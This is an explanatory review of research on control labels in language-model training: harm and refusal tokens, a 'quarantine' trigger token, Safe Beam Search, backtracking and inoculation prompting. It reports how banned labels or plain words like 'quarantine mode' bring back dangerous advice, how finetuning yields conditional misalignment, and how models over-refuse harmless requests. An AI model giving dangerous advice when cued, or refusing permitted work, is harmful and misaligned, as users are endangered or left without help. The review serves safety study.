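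Now suppose that in training the label came at random points inside deceitful passages. The model writes "Yes" 30% of the time, and may write the label only after that. If the label is banned, the model continues with "on Tuesday" instead, and the customer still hears the lie 30% of the time. Banning a label doesn't change the probabilities of the words that follow if its position has nothing to do with them, so here the ban only deletes the warning. Some developers have scattered harm labels through pretraining text in this way.

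An opening label works better because the labeller has seen the whole passage, so the model must learn to predict from the preceding text what the passage will contain, which is a form of lookahead. With perfect labels and a perfectly trained model, the ban would give exactly the model's distribution over unlabelled passages, but only for one passage at a time. Over a longer text, it has the same weakness as a word ban, because it doesn't make the model less likely to set up a scene in which somebody would lie.

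The 2024 essay puts the label for good behaviour first instead. In the training text, an opening and a closing label enclose everything written by a well-behaved AI, and human writing falls outside them. A program starts each answer after the opening label and stops generation as soon as the model writes the closing one. The design would fail if the model took on human motives without first writing the closing label. Dearnaley expects this failure to be extremely rare, because the training text would never show it, but recommends testing for it.

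### Keeping unlabelled text clean

In the quarantine experiment, every dangerous conversation had the token in its system prompt. Without the token, the main model still gave dangerous advice on 21% of test questions, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the quarantine documents. The behaviour the model learned with the label had therefore carried over to contexts without it.

Some of the reduction also had little to do with what the label meant. In other versions, documents describing a quarantine mode in which the AI behaves normally or relates everything to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge lowered the rate of dangerous advice by 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 32 for documents about unsafe behaviour.

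Even a perfect labeller wouldn't make this premise true, because text can teach a behaviour without being an instance of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of misaligned AI systems in pretraining data can make the finished model less aligned. A newspaper article about a deceitful AI isn't itself deceitful, so a correct labeller would leave it unlabelled. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, learned some basic French because a few of them quoted French phrases. A model could presumably learn how people lie in the same way, from honest reports that quote lies.

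### Behaving differently without the label

Dearnaley's plan depends most on what happens in contexts where the model would write the label if it could. O'Brien and colleagues imitated such contexts with plain English prompts that didn't contain the special token.

| System prompt | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% |
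| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% |

Before the training on dangerous advice, the rate of such advice was 0% under all four prompts, so the wording alone doesn't explain the increase. With "quarantine" in the prompt, the model gave dangerous advice about as often as the model without the documents did under an ordinary prompt. Leaving out the token protected users mainly when nothing else in the prompt resembled the training context.

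Experiments without any control label show the same pattern. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Training on insecure code alone can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis. After training on the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22% were misaligned when the prompt asked for the answer in a format used in Python code.

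*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies a related method, inoculation prompting, in which developers openly ask for the bad behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards. Prompts that brought back more of the behaviour also produced internal states closer to the training prompt's. A context that calls for a banned label may well produce such a state too, since the network processes the context before the ban takes effect. Refusal labels allow a more direct test because a program can ban them at the start of an answer.

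### What the ban does to the total

Let $q$ be the share of contexts that call for the label, $b_1$ the behaviour rate in those contexts when the model is free to write it, and $b_0$ the rate in all other contexts. After the ban, the rate in the contexts that call for the label changes from $b_1$ to $r$. The total behaviour rate is then

$$\text{before: } q\,b_1 + (1-q)\,b_0 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } q\,r + (1-q)\,b_0$$

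Suppose that 10% of contexts call for the label, and that the behaviour appears in 95% of outputs in those contexts and 2% of outputs elsewhere. Before the ban, the behaviour appears in 9.5% plus 1.8%, or 11.3%, of all outputs.

| In contexts that call for the label, after the ban | Rate there | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves as it does elsewhere | 2% | 2.0% |
| Half of the outputs still show the behaviour | 50% | 6.8% |
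| Nothing changes except the missing label | 95% | 11.3% |

These totals assume ordinary use. If an attacker sends only prompts that call for the label, the rate is $r$, which is 50% in the middle row.

#### Observing no label and forcing no label

A developer might try to estimate the result of a ban by looking at texts in which the model freely wrote no label. Only 2% of those show the behaviour. But they come from contexts that didn't call for the label, whereas a ban also forces the label to be absent in the others. If $k$ stands for the kind of context and $B$ for the behaviour, the two rates are

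$$p(B \mid \text{no label}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{no label})\,p(B \mid k, \text{no label})$$

$$p(B \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no label})) = \sum_k p(k)\,p(B \mid k, \text{no label})$$

where "do" marks something that the developer forces instead of observing. If contexts that call for the label always received it in training, the model has never seen how they continue without one. The training data then doesn't determine $r$, and only an experiment with the ban can measure it.

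*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly predicts that the box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model then picks a box at random but treats the choice as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance of winning is one in two. Similarly, a missing label is good evidence of honest text when the labeller was free to add one, but no evidence when a program has forbidden it.

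The comparison is limited because the prize is already in its box, whereas the passage after the label hasn't been written yet. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the prize were placed according to the choice, choosing a box would settle where the prize is. Banning a label can likewise change whatever the context has left open, such as whether the shop assistant lies, but it can't undo a request for a lie that is already in the prompt.

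Ending the text when the label appears, as in Dearnaley's 2024 design, avoids the problem. In the remaining texts, the model was free to write the label but didn't, so in the example 2% of them show the behaviour. This method loses 10% of the answers.

The label's probability before the ban is applied is less useful as a warning than Dearnaley hoped. It indicates whether the context calls for the label, which helps a developer decide which outputs to inspect, but it doesn't show what the model does once the label is banned. The probability may also fall during a long text. Once the model has written an unlabelled lie, its text resembles training documents in which the labeller missed the lies, so a good predictor would expect no label on the next lie either.

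### Objections and replies

One reader objected that a model unable to write the "bad" label couldn't explain why something is bad or warn anyone of danger. Dearnaley replied that the labeller should mark deceit but not discussion of it. If Alice honestly says that Bob is lying, her sentence gets no label, so a model barred from using the label can still write it.

This answers the objection if labellers can distinguish use from mention. Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-4 classify texts as using harmful language or only mentioning it. It misclassified mention as use in 20% of rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of rebuttals of misinformation. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors. The reply also makes it harder to keep unlabelled text free of discussion of deceit, since correctly labelled warnings remain in it. Lowering the labeller's threshold to catch more lies would instead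 put more honest warnings under the forbidden label.

Other readers worried that anyone able to insert the label for criminality, whether through a software bug or after stealing the model, could make the model behave criminally. Dearnaley agreed that publishing such a model would be unwise, and suggested training a second model to copy the first with the label permanently off. The second model would be bad at writing crime fiction, and Dearnaley thought regulation would still be necessary, partly because people would want models that can write convincing villains.

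The later experiments strengthen this objection, because users may not need the label. The word "quarantine" in plain English was enough to bring back much of the dangerous advice. Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, even harmless prompts could trigger misbehaviour if they resembled the training prompt or meant the opposite.

The third objection concerns behaviour unlike anything in the training data. In a comment under a follow-up essay, *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), a reader asked what the label would do when an AI considers a plan nobody has thought of before. Dearnaley answered that capable models extend a concept such as harm to new cases better than simple classifiers do, though not perfectly. Developers could also fill the training data with approving examples of AI systems that treat unfamiliar plans as harmful until proven otherwise.

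The reader replied that a model's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its labelling does. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the AI's ability. A letter to a politician in favour of peace may be harmless from an AI of human ability, but not from one that can foresee and exploit the letter's indirect effects. Dearnaley's original essay had already conceded that the method probably wouldn't fully extend to superhuman systems that invent new kinds of bad behaviour.

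Another reader expected the most capable systems to need reinforcement learning, which can produce strategies that no human author has described. O'Brien and colleagues offer some evidence that a label can help with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a model for dangerous advice while the quarantine token was in its prompt. In every run with their most varied set of documents, the model gave almost no dangerous advice once the token was removed. When they also rewarded it for following detailed formatting instructions, some of the dangerous advice came back whenever a test question included such instructions. The researchers also knew in advance which stage of training would teach the bad behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know this can't add the label at that stage.

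## Suppressing refusal labels

A refusal label is a control label that a chatbot writes at the start of an answer before declining a request. If a program blocks the label, a judge can check whether the chatbot still refuses.

William_S (2023), in *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, proposed such a label mainly to measure refusal. Chatbots usually sample their answers, so a model with a 99% chance of refusing will occasionally comply. The label's probability shows how close the decision was, which a single answer can't show. William_S also suggested separate labels for rude and dangerous requests. The chatbot might then refuse if the probability was above 50% for the rude label or above 1% for the dangerous one.

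Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model in this way. They finetuned Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, on a large set of ordinary conversations called UltraChat and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should decline. Each training answer began with the label "refuse" or "respond". In a second version, five category labels replaced "refuse":

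- humanizing, for requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its opinions
- incomplete, for questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise
- indeterminate, for questions without a settled answer
- safety, for harmful requests
- unsupported, for requests beyond the model's abilities, such as opening a web page

"Refusal" therefore has a broad meaning here. In one example, the question is when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". Under the label "refuse", the model points out that H.G. Wells wrote it. Under "respond", it answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1952.

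### Thresholds and biases

An operator can set a threshold $T$, so that the program writes "refuse" whenever the label's probability exceeds $T$ and "respond" otherwise. A threshold of 0 puts "refuse" before every answer, and a threshold of 1 amounts to a ban. A logit bias has a similar effect. With two labels, if the program always takes the more probable one, a bias of $B$ on "refuse" is equivalent to a threshold of

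$$T = \frac{1}{1+e^{B}}$$

A threshold of 0.1 thus corresponds to a bias of about 2.2.

Category labels allow finer control. Suppose a user asks for a stock tip, and the model gives the possible labels these invented probabilities:

| First label | Before | After a ban on "humanizing" |
|---|---|---|
| humanizing | 0.35 | 0 |
| unsupported | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| safety | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| respond | 0.45 | 0.69 |
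| *any refusal label* | *0.55* | *0.31* |

Choosing the most probable label would produce "respond". Category thresholding applies a threshold only to selected categories, so a threshold of 0.1 for humanizing requests would produce "humanizing" instead. Sum thresholding compares the total probability of all refusal labels, here 0.55, with the threshold. If the program samples its label, it still has a 31% chance of choosing another refusal label when "humanizing" is banned.

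Jain and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.1 to the humanizing and indeterminate categories. Refusals of humanizing requests rose from 85.2% to 90.1%, and refusals of indeterminate ones from 85.6% to 93.6%. Refusals of contrast questions, which are harmless but resemble questions the model should refuse, rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A bias of 4 on the same two labels had a similar effect. With a single refusal label, the same threshold raised refusals of contrast questions from 13.3% to 22.8%.

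To look for good thresholds with less computation, the researchers also counted refusals and answers from the labels alone. This needs only one pass through the model per question, but it assumes that the text matches the label.

### Blocking one category at a time

Jain and colleagues then blocked each category label in turn and used a larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, to judge the answers. Blocking a label generally reduced refusals in its own category and had little effect on refusals in the others.

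Humanizing requests were the exception. The model kept refusing many of them because it classified them under a neighbouring category. For example, it could decline to recommend a share because it lacked current prices, couldn't see the user's portfolio, or might give unsafe financial advice. An operator who counted only "humanizing" labels would miss this switch from one label to another.

Later studies of models' internal states suggest why some categories are separable. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* used a version of Llama-3 8B finetuned with category labels and found separate directions in its internal state that matched the categories. Models trained without such labels also have more than one kind of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found different directions for refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based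 on safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), steering the model along different directions also changed which kind of refusal was most common.

A model can give different reasons for refusing the same harmless question. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), researchers raised the activity of selected internal features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. One set of features made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, including one about learning Spanish, which it called "potentially dangerous". Another set made it refuse 7 of 50, typically saying that it was only a language model. If a model can refuse for several reasons, blocking the label for one leaves the others available.

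### When the model chooses its own label

The label and the text can also disagree when the model samples its labels normally. Jain and colleagues compared them in this setting on CoCoNot's test set, which contains 1,000 questions that call for a refusal and 379 contrast questions.

| Labels in training | First label | Text refuses | Text answers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal label | refuse | 1,019 | 29 | 3% |
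| One refusal label | respond | 46 | 277 | 14% |
| Five refusal labels | any refusal label | 945 | 43 | 4% |
| Five refusal labels | respond | 68 | 315 | 18% |

With a single refusal label, 46 of the 323 texts that began with "respond" were still refusals. The opposite mismatch was rarer, with 29 answers among 1,048 texts that began with "refuse". Some of those 29 count as answers because of how the researchers defined an answer. They had told the judge to count a disclaimer followed by an answer as an answer. For example, when asked for its opinion on climate change, one model wrote the label "humanizing" and a disclaimer that it had no opinions, then explained the scientific consensus.

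The model was free to write "refuse" when these rates were observed, so the 14% doesn't predict how often it would refuse if that label were banned.

### Turning the refusal labels off

Jain and colleagues used XSTest to measure the effect of banning the refusal labels completely. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. With the refusal labels banned, every output began with the label "respond". GPT-4 judged the outputs, and the table counts only full refusals.

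| Model | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| One refusal label | 16.4% | 90.5% |
| The same, label off | 5.6% | 63.5% |
| Five refusal labels | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| The same, labels off | 6.8% | 72.5% |

Most refusals of unsafe prompts remained, even though the model had just written a label indicating that it would answer. With the single label, their number fell from 181 to 127. Unnecessary refusals fell proportionally much more, from 41 to 14. The label probably matters most when the rest of the prompt leaves the decision open. A full ban is still a crude way to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because here it removed 54 appropriate refusals along with 27 unnecessary ones.

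Jain and colleagues found that the model sometimes declined a prompt under a category label other than "safety" and gave a reason to match that label. GPT-4, which judged the responses, counted these refusals as compliance, so they account for part of the drop in the measured refusal rate on safe prompts from 16.4% to 12.0%.

A similar result appears on CoCoNot, where the researchers varied the sum threshold from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 1, where no refusal label could appear, the average refusal rate over the five categories was still roughly 70%, far above the 18% when the model itself chose "respond". At a threshold of 0, where every text began with a refusal label, the model refused only about 60% of the contrast questions. In the earlier accounting formula, $r$ was much closer to the original behaviour rate than to the rate in unlabelled text.

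### Refusals that never had the label

Part of the remainder comes from UltraChat. A model trained on UltraChat alone refused 69% of humanizing requests, 55% of unsafe ones and about 40% in each of the other three categories. Jain and colleagues don't mention searching UltraChat for refusals, so any refusals in it presumably carried the label "respond" during training. If so, the model learned that a refusal can follow "respond", and banning "refuse" couldn't prevent those refusals.

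UltraChat doesn't seem to explain all of the refusals. The model trained on it alone refused an average of 48% across the five categories, while the labelled model refused roughly 70% under the ban. Some of what the labelled model learned under the refusal labels evidently carried over to "respond", much as dangerous advice carried over to prompts without the quarantine token in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

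The inherited refusals also appear in a separate test. Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, and added a similar number of answerable questions about earlier events. Its false-positive rate, the share of answerable questions it wrongly refused, never fell below about 0.35 at any threshold. The researchers link this floor to the refusals a model learns from the ordinary conversations.

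This doesn't mean that the model refused a third of all harmless questions. The test contains 200 questions about time and about 1,200 others, including CoCoNot questions from other categories that a model should decline. The scoring apparently treats refusals of these as false positives too. The results are reported as F1, a measure that combines the share of refusals that are correct with the share of target questions refused. At a false-positive rate of 0.35, a model wrongly refuses 420 of the 1,200 other questions. Even if it refused all 200 target questions, its F1 score would be only

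$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 200}{2 \times 200 + 420} \approx 0.49$$

The scores in the threshold test were below 0.5, so many of the "false" refusals were probably appropriate but outside the category the label was meant to control. The model trained on UltraChat alone refused only 1.3% of CoCoNot's contrast questions.

### Harmless examples near the boundary

Adding contrast examples to the training data reduces over-refusal more selectively than suppressing the refusal label. The model with a single refusal label refused 32.9% of contrast questions when trained on CoCoNot's refusals without contrast examples. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples, one for every ten refusals, lowered this to 13.3%. The model still refused 99.5% of unsafe requests, although refusals of incomplete questions fell from 96.4% to 90.7%. The same contrast examples helped less without labels, lowering over-refusal from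 31.8% to 18.2%.

The training examples teach the model which feature of a question should lead to a refusal. A model can't answer a question about Australia's unemployment rate "last month" unless it knows today's date, but it may be able to answer one about a specified past month. If every training question about unemployment is paired with a refusal, the model could learn to refuse questions about unemployment instead of questions that depend on an unknown date.

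Training a model to refuse one kind of question can make it refuse other kinds too. Jain and colleagues added refusals about recent events to Alpaca, a finetuning dataset with few refusals of its own. Adding 200 was enough to make the model refuse more trivia questions and more questions from other CoCoNot categories. The refusal label limited this spread when there were few refusals but helped less as their number grew. Adding one contrast example for each refusal kept the spread much smaller.

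### Labels written after the text

A model can also use labels to assess text it has already written. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models to look up documents and assess their own answers. The models write one label to request a search and others, called critique tokens, to indicate whether a document is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and whether the answer is useful. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still used Self-RAG as a strong baseline.

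In one example, the model wrote that a person had been a company's chief executive since 2010, although according to the retrieved document they stepped down in 2015. The model then labelled its sentence as contradicting the source. Banning that label would only make the model put a different label after the same false sentence.

Self-RAG therefore uses the labels to choose between sentences. It writes a candidate sentence $y$ for each retrieved document $d$ and calculates

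$$\text{score} = p(y \mid x, d) + \sum_G w_G s_G$$

where $x$ is the request and the text so far, $s_G$ the score from one type of critique label, and $w_G$ its weight. For support, the score is the probability of "fully supported" plus half that of "partially supported", after the program has rescaled the probabilities of all the support labels to sum to 1. A beam search keeps the best candidates. An operator can also discard any sentence that the model labels as unsupported, which removes the text along with the label.

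On questions that needed long answers with citations, the smaller Self-RAG model reached a citation precision of 67%, compared with 6% for Alpaca 7B given the same documents. Giving the support label more weight raised precision further but made the text less fluent. How well this works depends on the quality of the labels, which came from a separate critic model trained to copy GPT-4. The critic agreed with GPT-4 on 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels. In a check of only 20 cases per type, Asai and colleagues agreed with GPT-4 on 90% of the support labels.

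Banning the label that requests a search stops the searches, because the program searches only when that label appears. A refusal label triggers nothing outside the model, so banning it prevents refusals only to the extent that the following text depends on the label.

In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*, a model learns to write a special label whenever it is producing harmful content or is about to do so. A developer would want to keep this label visible because it serves as a signal of harm.

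### Other ways to reduce over-refusal

Most later methods for reducing over-refusal work on models without refusal labels, and several also make models comply with more unsafe requests, as Jain and colleagues' ban did. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) identified words in prompts that triggered refusals and tested three remedies on four Llama models: telling the model to ignore the words, rephrasing the prompt, and reducing the words' influence through the model's attention and a mild penalty on logits. All three made the models comply with more safe requests, but also with more unsafe ones.

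*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the logits during generation. Delaying the adjustment by one to three tokens reduced over-refusal further but also reduced safety.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) tries to treat malicious and harmless requests differently. When models wrongly refused a harmless question, the likely next tokens often included suitable words for an answer, but the models were still more likely to refuse. The method uses an extreme system prompt to identify the tokens that drive refusals, then strengthens them for malicious requests and removes their influence for harmless ones. This resembles PREADD's contrast between two prompts, except that the direction of steering depends on the request.

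Training can also help a model separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. To do this, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, leave the model unchanged and train one artificial token of about 4,096 numbers to put in front of the input. Unlike a refusal label, this token is always present. They report a better balance between safety and helpfulness across nine models and ten datasets.

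*Refuse without Refusal* changes the training answers instead. A typical refusal contains a statement such as "I can't help with that" and a reason. A model trained on both may learn to associate the statement with an alarming word such as "shoot", which also appears in a question about where to shoot a good photo. Training only on the reasons reduced false refusals while preserving safety.

*RISA* (2026) checks whether the model's finished answer is a refusal before determining whether to intervene, so it does not rely on a label or the first few tokens. However, the model is unchanged, so it may refuse again when asked for a new answer.

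## Harm labels in pretraining

Jain and colleagues added refusal labels during finetuning, when the model had already learned from harmful text how to answer harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labelled harmful text during pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues had done. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Korbak's model, on about 600 billion tokens.

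Two classifiers rated each text from 0 for harmless to 5 for the most harmful. The researchers used the higher of the two ratings so that fewer harmful texts would slip through. They then treated harmful text in four ways:

- A language model rewrote texts rated 1 to 3 with explanations and warnings. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
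- It turned texts rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason.
- It turned these conversations into articles about why such behaviour is wrong, which the researchers call moral education.
- A program inserted a harm label, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in harmful text. The labels amounted to 5% of the text's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. Harmless text never contained one.

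Since banning a randomly placed label would mostly just delete the warning, Maini and colleagues use the label's probability to choose between possible continuations.

### Safe Beam Search

Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, adds a filter to ordinary beam search. With 10 partial texts, as in the experiments, the program repeats these steps:

1. Extend each partial text by each of its most probable next tokens.
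2. Run the model on every extended text and read off the probability that the harm label comes next.
3. Discard the half of the extended texts with the highest label probabilities.
4. Keep the 10 most probable of the remaining texts.

At the end, the program returns the most probable text. The second step takes a lot of computation. If the program tries 10 extensions of each of the 10 texts, the model must process 100 texts for every new token, compared with 10 in an ordinary beam search.

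The program looks only one token ahead, but the label's probability reflects more than the next token. The classifiers rated whole passages, and the labels can appear anywhere in them. If $s$ is the text so far, a perfectly trained model would predict the label with a probability of about

$$p(\text{label} \mid s) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful} \mid s)$$

where $p(\text{harmful} \mid s)$ is the probability that the classifiers would rate the finished passage as harmful. The language model thus contains its own attribute classifier, with a scale that runs from 0 to 0.05.

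In the following invented example, the program has four candidates for the next word after "My neighbour is". In one case the text is a diary entry, and in the other a user has asked for an abusive post.

| Context | Next word | Probability | Label's probability afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | useless | 0.35 | 0.020 | discarded |
| Diary | late | 0.25 | 0.002 | chosen |
| Diary | scum | 0.25 | 0.040 | discarded |
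| Diary | kind | 0.15 | 0.001 | passes the filter |
| Abusive post | useless | 0.40 | 0.044 | chosen |
| Abusive post | scum | 0.30 | 0.048 | discarded |
| Abusive post | vermin | 0.20 | 0.049 | discarded |
| Abusive post | filth | 0.10 | 0.046 | passes the filter |

The filter removes both insults in the diary, but in the post every candidate is an insult and two of them pass. The filter only compares candidates with one another, so half of them pass no matter how harmful they are. It also discards half the candidates in a recipe for apple pie, where all the label probabilities are close to zero and the differences between them mean very little.

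A fixed limit, such as discarding every candidate with a label probability above 0.01, would reject all four words in the post, and the program could then give a standard refusal. But it could fail in long texts. In training, a harmful passage contains a label about every 20 tokens, so a long passage without one is probably harmless. Suppose the wording alone makes a passage 90% likely to be harmful. After 100 tokens without a label, a perfectly trained model would lower that to about 5%, because only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of harmful passages would have gone so long without one. The label's probability could therefore drop below the limit while the model continued to write harmful text. The relative filter would still work, because the candidates are all equally long and the missing labels don't change their ranking.

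### What each part contributed

Maini and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model complies with. On prompts for models that had only been pretrained, the rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for theirs. After all the models were trained to follow instructions, using conversations that included refusals, they rarely complied with harmful requests.

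The differences reappeared when the researchers finetuned the models on school mathematics problems. Although this training was unrelated to safety, it nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model pretrained on ordinary text. The table shows the rates after this training.

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Texts rated 0 and rewritten texts | 33.6% |
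| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with harm labels | about 8% |
| Standard pretraining, with harm labels only in finetuning | about 30% |

Training only on harmless text made the model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Overall, changes to the data other than labels lowered the compliance rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, and the step that added labels lowered it by another 12 percentage points.

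Those 12 points don't measure the effect of labels in pretraining alone. The model with labels in pretraining also saw some labelled answers during finetuning. Its pretraining data probably included the original harmful texts, which the model at 20.0% had seen only in rewritten form. Maini and colleagues don't state whether the model at 8% used Safe Beam Search or ordinary decoding, so part of the difference may come from using the labels in decoding rather than in training.

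The researchers conclude that labels belong in pretraining, because adding them only in finetuning produced a rate of 30%, almost four times the 8% produced by adding them in pretraining. But the finetuning-only model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten texts, refusals or moral education. A fairer comparison is between each labelled model and a similar one without labels. Labels in finetuning lowered the rate from 38.8% to 30%, or by just under a quarter, while the step that added them in pretraining lowered it from 20.0% to 8%, or by more than half. Labels in pretraining still look better, but by much less than comparing 30% with 8% suggests.

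### When the labels should start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same model size and data sources but varied the schedule. Their models trained only on harmless text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, after which the rewritten texts, refusals and labelled harmful texts joined the mixture. They tested the models with top-k sampling from the 10 most probable tokens and with Safe Beam Search. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

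| Test | Top-k sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Hostile prompts optimised against each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

With top-k sampling, the model that saw only harmless text was the least safe after pretraining, which supports Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering alone can make a model less safe. It also answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that trained on the full mixture from the start.

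The best starting point depends on the decoding method, so decoding itself must affect the results. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the harm label, because the study compares Safe Beam Search with random sampling, not ordinary beam search. If a model's most probable answer is a refusal, even unfiltered beam search should refuse more reliably than sampling.

Sam and colleagues suggest that Safe Beam Search benefits from an early start because it needs accurate label probabilities, and a model that sees labels throughout pretraining has more chance to learn which texts they belong to. But that model also sees two and a half times as much labelled text as one that starts at 60%, which could also explain the benefit. The researchers reply that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. That is true of top-k sampling, but with Safe Beam Search the model with the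 most labelled text was the safest on every test except the one with optimised prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of additional labels on Safe Beam Search.

The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to distinguish harmful from harmless text. The probes did best on the model that had seen labels from the start. Without labels, an early start improved them only slightly. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings for both this test and the examples used to build the original safety classifiers, so the result shows how well the models learned to recognise harm as GPT-4o-mini rates it. Even a clear internal distinction doesn't ensure safe behaviour. With top-k sampling, the model with labels from the start was less safe after pretraining than those that started at 20% or 60%, despite its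 better probe results.

Safe Beam Search also made the models with an early start refuse more harmless requests. Some answers broke off because the model wrote the harm label, which ends generation. An operator can replace such an answer with a standard refusal, but a user with a harmless question still gets no help. When these models answered, their answers were more often helpful. With top-k sampling, an early start slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests.

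### Labels that stop or discard a passage

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put the label after the text it describes. In their pretraining data, a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" follows each segment of up to about 100 words. An "Unsafe" verdict is followed by the type of harm and a token that ends the text, so the model learns to check its own writing at regular intervals and stop if the text has become harmful. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted attacks through its input better than both a standard model and the one from *Safety Pretraining*.

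They also tested whether harmless training data is enough, using an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. In this world, saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but telling somebody which drug to use to cause heart failure counts as harmful. A small model trained without any harmful text still complied with 43% of harmful requests after harmless finetuning, presumably because it could reverse the facts it knew. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought compliance close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. When they kept the harmless facts and added verdicts, the model complied with 2% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless questions correctly.

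Even if all the harmful text in the training data were labelled perfectly, a model could still combine harmless facts into a harmful statement. Checking the model's output can catch that statement whether or not it appeared in the training data.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) let a model write a reset token when its answer is becoming harmful, then start again. The user sees only the text after the token. The abandoned answer stays in the model's context while it writes the new one, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

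In the first stage of training, the model sees harmful openings followed by the reset token and a safe answer. The training objective excludes the harmful openings, so the model learns to reset after such text but not to write it. In the second stage, it learns from pairs of answers to prefer resetting to completing a harmful answer, but not to reset a safe one. Llama-3-8B used the reset token on only 0.2% of the harmful test prompts after the first stage and on 50% after the second.

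With the reset token, Llama gave harmful answers to 1.5% of prompts, compared with 5.2% after the same two stages of training without the token. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 6.1% with the token and 10.8% without it. Since Llama gave harmful answers to only about one prompt in 20 without the token, many of the resets it made with the token were probably unnecessary. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. On other tasks, the models hardly ever reset.

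Suppressing the reset token makes the output less safe, because the token removes bad passages. With a penalty of 20 on its logit, which divides its odds by almost 500 million, the share of harmful answers doubled to about 3%. That was still lower than the share for the model trained without the token, so the training seems to have made the model's first attempts safer too. A penalty of 5 avoided most of the delay caused by resets with little loss of safety.

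A full reset wastes a lot of work if only one sentence in a long answer is harmful, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a method that returns to the problematic point and replaces the text from there. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to go back. An operator can set the probability of backtracking separately for each type. Suppressing the token for one type would leave those violations in place, as would the model's failure to recognise them.

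### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting replaces a harm label with a request for the unwanted behaviour, made only during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* with training answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model instructed during training to speak Spanish later wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

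Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. In standard training, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then does less to make the model speak Spanish in general. A new special token can't have this effect unless the model has already learned what it means, so O'Brien and colleagues first trained their model on documents about the quarantine token.

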